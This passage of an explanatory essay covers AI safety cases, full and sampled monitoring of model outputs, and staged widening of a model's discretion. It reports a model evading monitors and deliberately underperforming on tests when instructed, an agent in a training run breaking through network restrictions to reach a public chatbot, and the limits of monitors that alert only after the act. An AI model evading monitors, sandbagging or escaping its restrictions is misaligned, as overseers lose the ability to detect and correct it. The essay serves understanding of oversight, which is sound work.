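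*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the practice of older industries to rethink what AI safety cases should be. One lesson from aviation, discussed earlier, is that testing can't establish a very low failure rate without strong prior beliefs. If so, a safety case for a model that could do great harm must either get those beliefs from how the model was formed or rely on controls. OpenAI seems to accept this for now. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and so depends heavily on security and on isolating the models.

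### Checking everything

Checking every result used to require a person to read each one, but software can now read them all. OpenAI runs a program over every fragment of text that its most capable models produce when they use tools, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. If the computing for one of the mother's letters costs 5 cents, monitoring adds a cent. At Ruth's starting rate, a one-cent check that caught every failure would save money whenever a failure cost more than about $48.

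No monitor catches every failure, and those it misses may be the important ones. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed on tests without being detected and sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. Because it was following instructions, this shows that it can evade monitors but not that it tends to. Monitors may also be language models themselves, with blind spots like those of the model they watch.

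The other difficulty is that a monitor often raises the alarm only after the act. On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, Mint reports. The monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause a serious case if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With a bad payment, there are only seconds to stop it before the bank sends it.

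### Checking a sample

A company that can't afford to have a person check every result can still have one check a random sample. If each check costs $1, checking one result in 100 over a million uses costs $10,000 instead of $1 million. If the model is unsound and fails once in 100 uses, the reviewer will on average catch the first failure after about 10,000 uses, by which time there will have been about 100 failures. Stopping there prevents the other 9,900 failures expected over the million uses.

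Checking a random 1 per cent of a model's results gives almost no protection against a failure that only has to happen once. If a model would wipe a hospital's records at the first opportunity, there is a 99 per cent chance that it would do so in a result nobody checked. Sampling suits moderate, repeated losses, such as wrong bills, but catastrophic acts need full checks or restrictions that make them impossible.

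Samples of real work also have an advantage over tests, because a model cannot tell which pieces will be checked if a program picks them after the work is done. A cautious model might assume that any task could be checked later, but then it would behave well on all of them, at least while the sampling continued. So the son may learn more from 300 ordinary letters that he picks at random and reads afterwards than from 300 that a tester has made up.

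He should also read more of them at the start, much as airlines do with new pilots. The first 300 clean checks moved the manager's threshold for Ruth from $4,800 to $50,000, and the next 300 would move it only to about $95,000. It could never go above $100,000, because even a sound pharmacist makes one error in 100,000.

### Widening discretion by stages

The son can also keep p × L small by limiting L. He could let the model pay bills of up to £50 without reading them himself, then raise the limit to £200 after some months without trouble. At 40 letters a month, it would take more than seven months to collect 300 handled without a failure. He could gather evidence faster if the company published the failures that other users report, because their copies of the model are the same as his.

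OpenAI moves its models through stages on a larger scale, from isolated research environments to practical work by employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. The company kept the strongest cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers.

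An earlier case shows why it can be worth going slowly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work for long periods. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. Limited use revealed the failures while few people were exposed to them.

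A developer can also return to an earlier stage. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Just over three weeks later, an agent reached the chatbot, and OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools in training and testing until it had taken further precautions.

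A weakness of reducing checks in stages is that good conduct with small sums may not carry over to large ones. Three hundred properly handled gas bills give the son good evidence about how the model handles gas bills, but much weaker evidence about how it will handle the first letter that gives it a reason to do something else. Kearns found a similar problem when his friend drove from the suburb into San Francisco. A new kind of task should therefore start with its own lower limit, even if the model has done well elsewhere.

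New versions raise the same question. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a customer with a long clean record from GPT-6 Astra might have kept reading only one result in 100, even though the new model behaved worse than the old one. How much of the old record still counts depends on how much the developer changed, which users seldom know. When they don't know, it is safer to go back to the first stage and read the letters again for a while.
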